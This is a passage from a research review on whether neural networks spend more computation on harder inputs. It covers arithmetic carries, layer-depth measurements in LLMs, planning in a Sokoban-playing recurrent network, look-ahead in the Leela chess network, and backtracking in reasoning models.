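*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) reports that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, mostly look only one column ahead for a carry. That is enough for 147 + 293, because the tens add up to 13 and must produce a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the units produce a carry. The models made most of their errors on sums like this, including those where the units produced no carry.

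The paper calculates that guessing in these cases would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral. But the calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common total and comes up 10% of the time, so guessing would give about 95%. Both models did better than that when the prompt included a solved example (98.0% and 97.5%), so they probably resolve some cascades, but neither had a reliable backup when looking one column ahead wasn't enough.

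A model can also represent a carry without that representation controlling the answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B while it worked through sums in writing. He then tried to switch the carry into one column, using 64 pairs of sums in which this should change only one digit of the answer. Copying activations directly never produced the predicted answer. A method that learned which part of the activations to swap succeeded in 12.5% of cases in the fully trained model and 1.6% in an earlier version. The carry may be spread across the network in a form these methods miss, or the model may reach its answer without using the carry.

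## Network depth: whether harder questions use more layers

Adding numbers with a long cascade of carries takes several steps, as does answering many other hard questions. Each layer of a transformer can build only on the layers before it, so depth is a natural place to look for a fast path and a slow one. The early layers would answer easy questions, and the later layers would mainly process questions the early layers had not resolved.

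A model's *effective depth* on an input is roughly the number of layers that contribute substantially to processing it. Depth use is *adaptive* if effective depth increases with question difficulty.

### Measuring how much depth a question uses

The logit lens gives a provisional prediction after each layer. Researchers compare each one with the final prediction, either by measuring the KL divergence between their probabilities or by counting the top-five tokens they share. If the provisional prediction stops changing at layer 12 on an easy question and at layer 25 on a hard one, the network seems to have used more layers for the hard question.

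Another approach measures how much each layer changes the residual stream. The relative size of a layer's contribution is the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the stream's current vector. The cosine similarity between these two vectors compares their directions. If the stream holds (10, 0), a layer that adds (1, 0) strengthens what is there (cosine similarity 1), one that adds (−1, 0) partly erases it (−1), and one that adds (0, 1) writes something new (0).

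A small contribution can still matter, so researchers also skip layers. They carry the residual stream past one layer unchanged and record how much the outputs of later layers change. If the skipped layer computes an intermediate result, the layers that use this result should change a lot. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, summarised such measurements in a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by importance:

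depth score = Σ (layer number × importance) / Σ importance

If the layers of a four-layer model have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If the importances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 30/10 = 3.

Patching can show at which layer information moves between positions. A researcher changes one word of a question so that the answer changes, then replaces the vector at one position and layer with the corresponding vector from the original question. If patching at the changed word restores the original answer, later positions haven't yet picked up what that word contributes. If patching at the last position restores it, the information has already arrived there.

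### Averages that hardly change with difficulty

Csordás and colleagues mostly studied the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems. Around the middle of the network, the layers' relative contributions dropped sharply, and the layers switched from mostly erasing what was in the residual stream to strengthening it. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the model computed at later tokens, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The second half therefore seems to adjust the current prediction more than it produces intermediate results for later use.

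They then compared depth scores across difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, and across MQuAKE questions that chain together different numbers of facts. With 20 questions at each level, the score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of facts.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended this work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It defined effective depth in three ways: the layer where the average cosine similarity turns from negative to positive, the layer where the KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the overlap in top-five tokens first exceeds 0.3. The table gives these layers for everyday text (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K) and contest maths (AIME24).

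| Model and measure | Everyday text | School maths | Contest maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct (28 layers), cosine similarity | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| 7B Instruct, KL divergence | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 7B Instruct, top-five overlap | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 32B (64 layers), cosine similarity | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| 32B, KL divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| 32B, top-five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |

The 32B model processes contest maths three layers deeper than everyday text on one measure and one layer shallower on the other two. Models trained to write long reasoning showed no greater depth per token.

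Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are sometimes erratic. For one 1.5B model, the KL measure put effective depth at layer 20 on everyday text, layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on contest maths. All three measures are also meant to locate a boundary between two stages of processing. If that boundary has a fixed place in the network, they would not detect a difference in how much the later stage does.

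It seems that training can produce models that vary how many layers they use. When Csordás and colleagues trained models from scratch on maths problems, the models used more layers for later steps of a calculation, at least in the four examples they examined. The effect was stronger when the loss covered only the answers and not the text of the questions. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly failed to produce the effect.

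### Guessing early and refining later

Readouts at single tokens vary more. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* and described a pattern they call guess-then-refine. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. A common word such as "the" is the best guess when the model has gathered little context. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early guesses.

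The early guess is a kind of default, but it needs replacing four times out of five, so the later layers are hardly reserved for exceptional cases.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the model settled on easier words in earlier layers. When its final prediction was a word like "a" or "the", that word first reached the top of the ranking around layer 5 of 32, on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so nearer layer 20. When Pythia recalled a fact three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has already written the earlier ones, as with "City" after "New York".

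Token frequency explains some of this. A lens that always returned "the" would be right from the first layer whenever the final prediction was "the", so an early match needn't mean that the model computed how easy the token was. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same dependence on frequency in five Pythia models, where predictions of rare tokens settled later than predictions of common ones, by 0.4 layers in the smallest model and 7 in the largest. The gap was similar under the tuned lens, so it isn't just an artifact of the logit lens.

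A prediction can also settle later without the network using more layers. Suppose that between layers 20 and 28 the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grows steadily from −2 to 6 on an easy question, and from −2 to 2 on a hard one. The right answer becomes the top prediction at layer 22 on the easy question and at layer 24 on the hard one, although the same eight layers contributed to both.

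This problem affects a more sensitive probe, *HyperLens* (Lu, Fan and Xu, 2026), which runs each intermediate vector through the model's last few layers before decoding it. In Qwen2.5-7B, easy and hard coding tasks looked alike under the ordinary logit lens but differed when the vectors passed through five more layers. *HyperLens* sums 1 minus the model's confidence over the layers where confidence is rising, which gave 1.78 for the easy tasks and 3.05 for the hard ones. A model that ends up less confident will score higher on this sum even if its confidence rises over the same layers. For each model, the paper also reports whichever of three probe settings gave the largest gap. Confidence began to rise at about the same layer on every dataset. The probe therefore shows that the model is less certain while processing hard tasks, but not that hard tasks use layers that easy tasks don't.

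### Questions whose steps depend on one another

The strongest reason to expect harder questions to use more layers is that some require steps that depend on earlier ones. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model that doesn't know the answer outright must find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues copied a model's internal vectors into a separate prompt that makes the model describe them in words. On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate entity first became readable around layer 8 of 40 and the answer around layer 17.

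A model can run out of layers for the second step of a two-step question. Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong although it could answer correctly about each fact separately, copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, and resumed the computation from there. This runs some of the layers a second time, which an ordinary model can't do when a question needs more steps. In up to 66% of these failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. Since the researchers searched for the best choice on each question, that figure is an upper limit on what a practical method could correct.

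In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers trained from scratch on questions about invented people handled the steps of a question in order across their layers. A typical question was "Who is the instructor of the teacher of [person]?" In a model trained on four-step questions, patching the first intermediate person had an effect mainly in the first layer, patching the second in the next two, and patching later people in deeper layers. Learning the four-step task took 100 times as many training questions as learning the two-step task.

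They also proved that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers L must grow in proportion to the number of steps k:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d the width and H the number of attention heads, and the proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on whom the question is about. The bound is so loose that, with 16 bits, a width of 768 and 12 heads, it requires a second layer only when k passes about 1.2 million. The experiment gives better evidence than the theorem does that models use several layers for four steps. But it tested patching only on four-step questions, so it doesn't show whether the same model would finish an easier question in fewer layers.

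Larger models trained on ordinary text don't always follow this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same decoding method as Biran and colleagues on questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. At the last word of the question, the answer first became readable at layer 10.1 on average for two-step questions, 4.6 for three-step questions and 4.2 for four-step questions. On the four-step questions, the answer became readable before the first intermediate entity did (layer 5.6). Liu and colleagues suggest that the model recalls likely answers in parallel from several words of the question, and that later attention layers select among them. Another possible explanation is that some long questions have answers that are easy to guess, and the model is more likely to get those questions right.

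*PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that the logit lens ranks first partway through, so an answer that is readable early isn't necessarily settled. But if Liu and colleagues are right about parallel recall, the number of facts in a question is a poor guide to how many layers it needs, which would help explain the flat depth scores on MQuAKE.

### Family relations of two to ten steps

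*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose difficulty is easier to control. In a two-step story, for example, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Stories have up to ten steps and no irrelevant facts, and each of the 14 possible answers is a single token. The researchers tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models, with about 120 million to 14 billion parameters, on 100 stories of each length.

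Under the logit lens, family words dominated the provisional predictions from about two-thirds of the way through each model. In most of the smaller models, accuracy stayed low and started to rise at the same layer regardless of the story's length. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy started to rise several layers earlier on the easier stories than on the harder ones.

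Curth and colleagues then used patching to follow the information in one relation. They replaced "brother" with "father", for example, so that the answer changed from "brother" to "uncle". They measured how far each patch restored the original answer's lead over the new one:

recovery = (patched lead − changed lead) / (original lead − changed lead)

If "brother" leads "uncle" by 4 in the original story and by −2 in the changed one, a patch that brings the lead to 1 has a recovery of 3/6, or 50%.

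In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. On average, it also started to reach the last position earlier, but the second result didn't recur in stories with a wider mix of relations. The pretrained models therefore seem to use more layers on longer stories by starting earlier.

The earlier start need not be a response to difficulty. Attention in these models doesn't reach later words, so the computation at an early word can't depend on how long the story is. A longer story has more later words that can pick up the information, and this alone might produce the earlier start.

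#### After fine-tuning

Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories, using two methods. They applied LoRA, which adds small trainable adjustments to a model's weights, only to the attention layers. They also used full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. In both cases the loss covered only the answer, and the models learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on.

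| Result | LoRA on attention | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Longer stories settle later under the logit lens | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Longer stories mix information over more layers | Yes | Yes, and over more of the network |
| Accuracy on stories of 11 to 15 steps | Held up | Fell |
| General language ability | Kept | Lost |

Full fine-tuning gives the clearest case of adaptive depth. The loss rewarded correct answers regardless of when the model reached them, so the timing is emergent. But this adaptation has a major drawback, because early layers normally combine fragments of words into more meaningful units, and a model that must still handle ordinary text can't use those layers for family relations instead. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models failed on longer stories because they had already learned to use all their layers on stories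 of the training lengths.

### Why the averages could miss it

The earlier studies averaged over many tokens, and most tokens in a worked solution are easy. If one token in 20 used six extra layers, the average would rise by only 0.3 of a layer. When the answer is a single token, the researchers know which token to examine.

Another limitation of the depth score is that it would barely change if a hard question made the late layers have more effect on the current token. Csordás and colleagues calculated the score from each layer's effect on *later* tokens, and they had already found that the second half of the network has little such effect.

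The contest problems and the family stories also differed in what made them difficult. A contest problem may be hard because it takes an unusual idea, even if no single token needs a longer chain of steps. Contest problems also differ from everyday sentences in subject and format. Family stories vary mainly in the number of steps they require, although stories with more steps are also longer.

These reasons make the positive results in larger models credible, but the effect is modest and its cause is uncertain. As in the example of the growing lead, accuracy on hard stories could rise at later layers because the right answer's lead grows more slowly, even if easy and hard stories use the same layers. The curves would also look the same whether a part of the network responded to the number of relations in the story or to an early answer that was still unsettled.

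### When one layer's result decides what the next extracts

Every question could also use every layer, with earlier results determining what each layer does. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, call this adaptive inference. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in its input. Each input had its own hidden list of numbers, θ, and gave example pairs of x and y, where y was the sum of the entries of x weighted by θ, plus noise. The network had to predict y for a new x.

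Each layer could extract only a limited number of summary values, or measurements, from the examples. If eight layers take one measurement each, every measurement after the first can depend on earlier results, which isn't possible when a single layer takes all eight at once.

Whether this helps depends on which lists are likely. If the numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, the uncertainty left after a measurement is the same whatever the result, so a fixed set of measurements does just as well. Raj and Reddy therefore made the results matter by arranging 255 numbers in a binary tree with eight levels. In each list, only the numbers along a single path are nonzero, and the sign of each determines which branch the path takes next. Once the network has measured the number at the top, only one of the two below it is worth measuring.

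A fixed strategy can measure a whole level at once, but the signal gets weaker relative to the noise as the level gets wider. With the amount of noise used, the theory predicts that a fixed strategy works for about 2.8 levels, and a strategy that follows the path works for about 5.6.

The trained networks' results largely matched the theory. Depth made no difference with Gaussian lists. With the tree, the deep network had a lower error than the one-layer networks and the best fixed strategy the researchers could find, but a higher error than the path-following strategy.

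They confirmed the mechanism with a version of patching. They recorded the settings that determined what each layer extracted on one input, then reused them from a chosen layer onwards while the network processed another input. The error was large when the two inputs' paths separated near the top of the tree and the replacement began early, and absent when the paths were close or the replacement began late. So the early results determine which later measurements are useful, and the network uses each possible measurement conditionally.

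Training produced this routing without instructions to follow the tree, but the architecture made it easy because each feed-forward block directly sets what the next attention step extracts. The patching result also held in a more conventional linear-attention transformer. The first measurement returns a sign, and either sign leads to another measurement, so the routing isn't a fallback that depends on the first measurement failing.

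### Settling early without skipping work

A standard transformer runs all its layers, even after its prediction has settled. The closest it can come to stopping early is for its later layers to add almost nothing to an answer that is already good. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that models with trained stopping gates can stop sooner, though they sometimes stop at a poor point.

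Balogh (*Darkness Visible*, 2026) tested this on the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small. He counted how many of seven specific neurons were active on each token, which indicates how predictable the text is there. When none was active, the layer raised the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average. With four active it raised it by 0.014, and with all seven it lowered it by 0.020. Five or more were active on 89% of the 204,800 tokens, so on most text the layer slightly lowered the correct token's probability instead of leaving it unchanged.

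Whether that counts as harm depends on the measure. When all seven neurons were active, the layer moved the correct token into first place more than twice as often as it moved it out. Curth and colleagues also found that the final layers of almost all their models spread probability over more words, perhaps because this makes the predictions less overconfident.

Balogh calls a group of 20 neurons in this layer an "exception handler", which suggests a fallback. Deleting all 20 worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by about 2%. Deleting just five of them worsened predictions when few of the seven indicator neurons were active and slightly improved predictions when many were. This is good evidence that the model uses the group conditionally, but the evidence about what triggers it is weaker. The neuron that best indicates an exception responds to fragments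 of words and is inactive on complete ones, so the type of token might activate the group whether or not the earlier layers have a good prediction. Deleting that neuron alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so it indicates when the group is active but does not activate it.

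## Game-playing networks that stall to plan

Unlike a standard transformer, a game-playing network can take longer over a hard position if it keeps a memory between moves and the game allows delay. One network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban seems to do this. On some levels it walks in a small circle before touching a box, and its plan for the boxes improves as it walks.

### The puzzle and the network

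In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used levels with four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area.

Their network follows a 2019 design by Arthur Guez and colleagues. It has three layers, each of which stores 64 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them mostly from the neighbouring squares. The three layers run three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in a row. The stored numbers carry over to the next move, so the network can continue unfinished work.

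The network learned through reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected. It received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and it lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It was not directly rewarded for planning, and it had no built-in simulator of the game. After about two billion steps, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium ones.

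Because every step costs reward, we would expect training to remove pointless circles. A four-step circle costs 0.4 points, so it pays only if it raises the chance of the 10-point bonus by more than 4 percentage points. (Training also discounted later rewards by 3% per step, so the real threshold was higher.)

### Reading the plan and rewriting it

To read the network's plan, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes, which are simple linear formulas applied to the network's stored numbers. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. They scored the probes by F1, which penalizes both false predictions and missed ones. For example, if a probe predicts 10 pushes and gets 6 right, but 12 happen, its F1 is 2 × 6 / (10 + 12), or 55%. The box probe scored 86.4%, and it could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead.

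To test whether the network uses this plan, the researchers also changed the stored numbers at a square just enough for the probe to give a different direction, then checked whether the agent pushed the box that way. It did so 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures seemed to involve pushes that would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. Edits based on a similar probe for the agent's own path had much less effect (20.7% by the same generous count).

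In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a network of this design that they trained themselves. They built 200 levels in which the agent could push a box along a short route or a long one. Writing the long route into the last layer made the agent take it in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random changes of similar size. Their probes also showed the plan growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and sometimes changing when the first route turned out to be blocked.

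The network plans better when it has extra time. Researchers can give it "thinking steps", during which it sees the same picture again and its moves have no effect. Six of these at the start of a level raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. On the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it otherwise put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

### Walking in circles

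Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 circles on medium levels, and most of these circles began in the first five steps. To test whether the agent circles when its plan is poor, they used the hardest levels. They paired each step in a circle with a step at the same point in a random episode where the agent wasn't circling.

| Measurement | Circles | Matched steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plan accuracy (F1) at the start | 51% | 68% |
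| Gain in accuracy per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The first row is stronger evidence than the second, because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%, and the researchers matched the steps by time but not by starting accuracy. Even the first row could have another explanation, since a confusing layout might both make the plan less accurate and send the agent in circles.

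The thinking steps help to rule this out because they let the plan develop while the layout stays the same. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of the circles the agent would otherwise have made in its first five steps. In another test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to start a circle, then gave it as many thinking steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path it would have taken after the circle, and did so for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution. The circles therefore seem to matter mainly because they give the agent time to plan.

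They also trained new versions of the network that had the option of doing nothing. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for doing nothing was between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the penalty for doing nothing, the more often the network did it. The total number of steps it spent circling or standing still stayed roughly constant, so standing still had replaced many of the circles. If the circles were simple navigation errors, they wouldn't become rarer when the penalty for standing still was reduced. Some circles remained even at the lowest penalty, and those may be accidents.

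### What triggers the pacing

The thinking-step experiment resembles the test for the invented cat classifier, where a researcher changes the default's result without changing the photo. But thinking steps also change how long the network has been running. A network that circled for its first few steps, whatever its plan, would also circle less after a delay. The matched comparison counts against this explanation because, at the same point in time, plans were worse when the network circled. Together, the two results make an unfinished plan the most likely trigger for circling.

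Nobody has identified the internal signal that connects the plan to the pacing. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was moving in a circle had an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always predicted yes, so the network may not represent stalling.

The agent may pace without detecting that its plan is unfinished. An unfinished plan might give it no firm direction, so that it wanders off and comes back. On one hand-made level with two equally good routes, it walked three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. Pacing could have begun as this kind of indecision and survived training because the benefit of extra planning time outweighed the lost reward. The unfinished plan would still be the cause. Writing a complete plan into the network's memory before the first move would test this directly. If the pacing disappeared without any extra time to plan,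 the state of the plan would clearly be the trigger.

The trigger is also unreliable. If the agent always paced for long enough, forced thinking steps wouldn't raise its success rate.

### How a blocked route gives way to another

Extra time helps only if the network can correct a bad plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used the same network's weights to trace how it does this. They could read the plan without probes. Each layer outputs 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the grid with one number per square. In a "box right" channel, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there.

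Researchers classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which hold the planned movements of the boxes or the agent. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier computation cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels picked at random.

The network builds and corrects a route in four ways:

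1. Weights that read the picture switch on squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so going straight is the default.
3. Walls put negative values into the path channels. The weights that extend paths also carry these values back along a blocked path and erase it.
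4. Channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a junction the path straight ahead has a strength of 0.9 and the turn has 0.4. If each path's strength is reduced by the other's, the straight path keeps 0.5 and the turn falls to −0.5. A dead end then sends back −0.7, which lowers the straight path's initial strength from 0.9 to 0.2. After subtraction, the turn is now the stronger option, at 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

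The researchers watched this happen on a 20-by-20 level. A path growing backwards from the target continued straight at a junction, hit a wall, turned and hit another wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weakened the path at the junction. The other branch then grew until it joined the path from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

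They repeated this intervention on examples from 512 levels in which a planned step had faded next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% of cases in the channels for the next ten or so moves. The rate was probably lower for the nearer moves because negative values have other functions in those channels, such as suppressing competing directions.

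When the network's preferred route fails, a negative value spreads back from the obstacle and the network switches to an alternative route. Both routes use the same channels, and the same weights extend them. The researchers didn't find a set of weights that stays idle until the first route fails, so there is no separate fallback to remove.

### Whether the network compares plans

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They found no separate values for competing plans. The number of thinking steps a level needed also had little relation to the number of positions the A* search algorithm had to examine.

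The later paper complicates that conclusion, because the inhibition between directions is a kind of comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that a path's strength works somewhat like a value, which targets raise and obstacles lower, but that it doesn't measure reward. In one test they wrote two partial routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, although every extra step reduces reward. When the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter. It usually picks short routes because they connect to the target first.

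This network searches in Wentworth's broad sense, but hardly in Vendrov's, which requires evaluating many candidates. It makes the comparison in the channels that store the plan, and neither paper found a separate search module.

### What the architecture supplied

Guez and colleagues' design lets the network compute for longer. It runs the same weights repeatedly, keeps its memory from one move to the next and stores that memory as a map of the grid. When the network moves in a circle, it runs its usual computation more times.

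The networks learned to use these resources during training. The inhibition between directions appeared within the first 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. The benefit from extra thinking time developed mostly within the first 70 million. In Bush and colleagues' network, checkpoints whose plans were easier to read also gained more from extra time. Four other networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from different random starting weights developed similar path channels and extension weights, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

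Comparison with a ResNet, which runs its layers once per move and keeps no memory between moves, helps separate the two contributions. A probe could read the planned box movements from the ResNet with an F1 of 84.5%, so planning doesn't require recurrence. But the ResNet's plan was no better after several moves than after one, so walking in a circle wouldn't improve it.

More time can't fix every bad plan either. The researchers adapted the recurrent network to larger boards and tested it on zigzag corridors. It solved them up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones no matter how much time it had. The path signal faded before it reached the end. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25.

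### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a search program that explores possible lines of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer with one token per square. It chooses each move in a single pass, so it can't stall to plan, but it is still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

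The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning line. They removed those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve and those that the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the starting player's second. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched the main network's internal values from the changed board into its run on the original, one square at a time.

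In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move. The average effect would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the unrelated square with the largest effect in each puzzle would, on average, lower 50% only to about 37%.

Head 12 in layer 12 carries part of this information, often from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, zeroing that one connection was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

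Nobody designed a head for this purpose, but the training target encouraged look-ahead. The network had to predict, without running a search, the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network.

### Easy positions remain untested

The puzzles can't show whether Leela looks ahead only when it needs to. Jenner and colleagues selected positions where simple pattern recognition was likely to fail, because look-ahead would be easiest to find there. A network that looked ahead in every position would give the same results. The researchers explicitly don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

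*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker effects from the fifth and seventh moves, mostly using the same hard puzzles. The heads involved varied with the kind of tactic. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, and when the line ended in checkmate. Head 17 in the same layer mattered more in longer lines without checkmate. So the network uses these heads conditionally, but the known conditions are patterns of play. Nobody has shown that a failed first choice activates them.

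Jenner and colleagues' filtering also favoured one of these patterns. The opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to in 83% of the puzzles that remained, compared with 47% of the original set. A fair comparison of easy and hard positions would therefore have to have the same mix of these patterns in both groups.

Repeating the patching on easy puzzles might not settle the question. Both the main network and the weaker one can solve these puzzles, so it could be hard to find board changes that affect only the main network. A small effect would also be ambiguous, because look-ahead might be inactive or might be running alongside a simple heuristic that is enough to find the move. It would help to compare how accurately a probe reads the third move on matched easy and hard puzzles. If the accuracy were equal, the network would probably be working out the third move in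 both.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

If look-ahead were a fallback, we would expect its answer to prevail when simpler preferences favor the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports many cases where it doesn't. They adapted the logit lens to read Leela's preferred move after every layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output didn't. Patching and probes showed look-ahead operating in these puzzles much as it does in puzzles that the network solves.

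About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move. In 63.4% of them, the winning move was still ahead after the last attention layer, and the final feed-forward layer reversed the ranking. When steered to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Here a general preference for safety overrides the calculated line, which is the reverse of what a fallback would do. But the researchers selected puzzles where the calculation was overridden, so these results don't show how often it determines the move.

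Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a position where a newer Leela network missed a checkmate in one move, giving the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They found that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. Cruz's results also suggest this. In puzzles where the older network gave two first moves about equal probability, patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other first move. If the network evaluates several moves at once, it can look ahead without a quick first choice having to fail first.

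## Reasoning models: when they backtrack or think longer

A language model produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Extra text therefore gives the model more passes through its layers and a place to keep intermediate results. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of thought before they answer. They often backtrack, dropping one line of argument and trying another, typically after a word like "Wait". Like the Sokoban network that walks in circles, they gain computing time by delaying. The extra writing is a fallback if a failing first attempt triggers it.

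### Rewarding right answers

Developers can produce this behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, used a common version called GRPO, which scores each solution against the others in its group:

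advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two solutions out of eight are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The formula doesn't include length. But if solutions that include a check are right more often, training makes checks more common, and the text gets longer as an emergent effect. Unlike the Sokoban reward, this basic reward doesn't penalize taking longer, so training does little to remove useless checks.

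Distilled models learn long reasoning, including backtracking, by imitation, because developers fine-tune them on text that a stronger reasoning model wrote. Some models also have a designed setting for how much they reason. For example, the person running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b picks one of several reasoning levels. If the model writes more at the high level, that is because of the setting rather than anything the model worked out about the question.

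### Telling a base model when to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared nine reasoning models with the base models they came from. They trained small sparse autoencoders on the average activations of sentences in the reasoning text, which sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories per model by their role in the reasoning.

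They then learned a steering vector for each category. They ran both models on text the reasoning model had written and found the positions where the two predicted different next tokens. At those positions, they adjusted the vectors so that adding one to the base model's activations made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. A small extra network set the strength of the steering.

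The resulting hybrid runs both models side by side. When they predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. When their predictions differ, the reasoning model's activations determine a category, and the base model generates the token with that category's vector added.

In the version published in 2026, the hybrid steered about 5% to 12% of tokens for the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, and closed roughly 76% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models on three sets of maths problems. In the largest of these pairs, the base model solved 69.5% of school maths problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, they solved 61.1%, 81.8% and 95.8%. For the four distilled models, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap on average.

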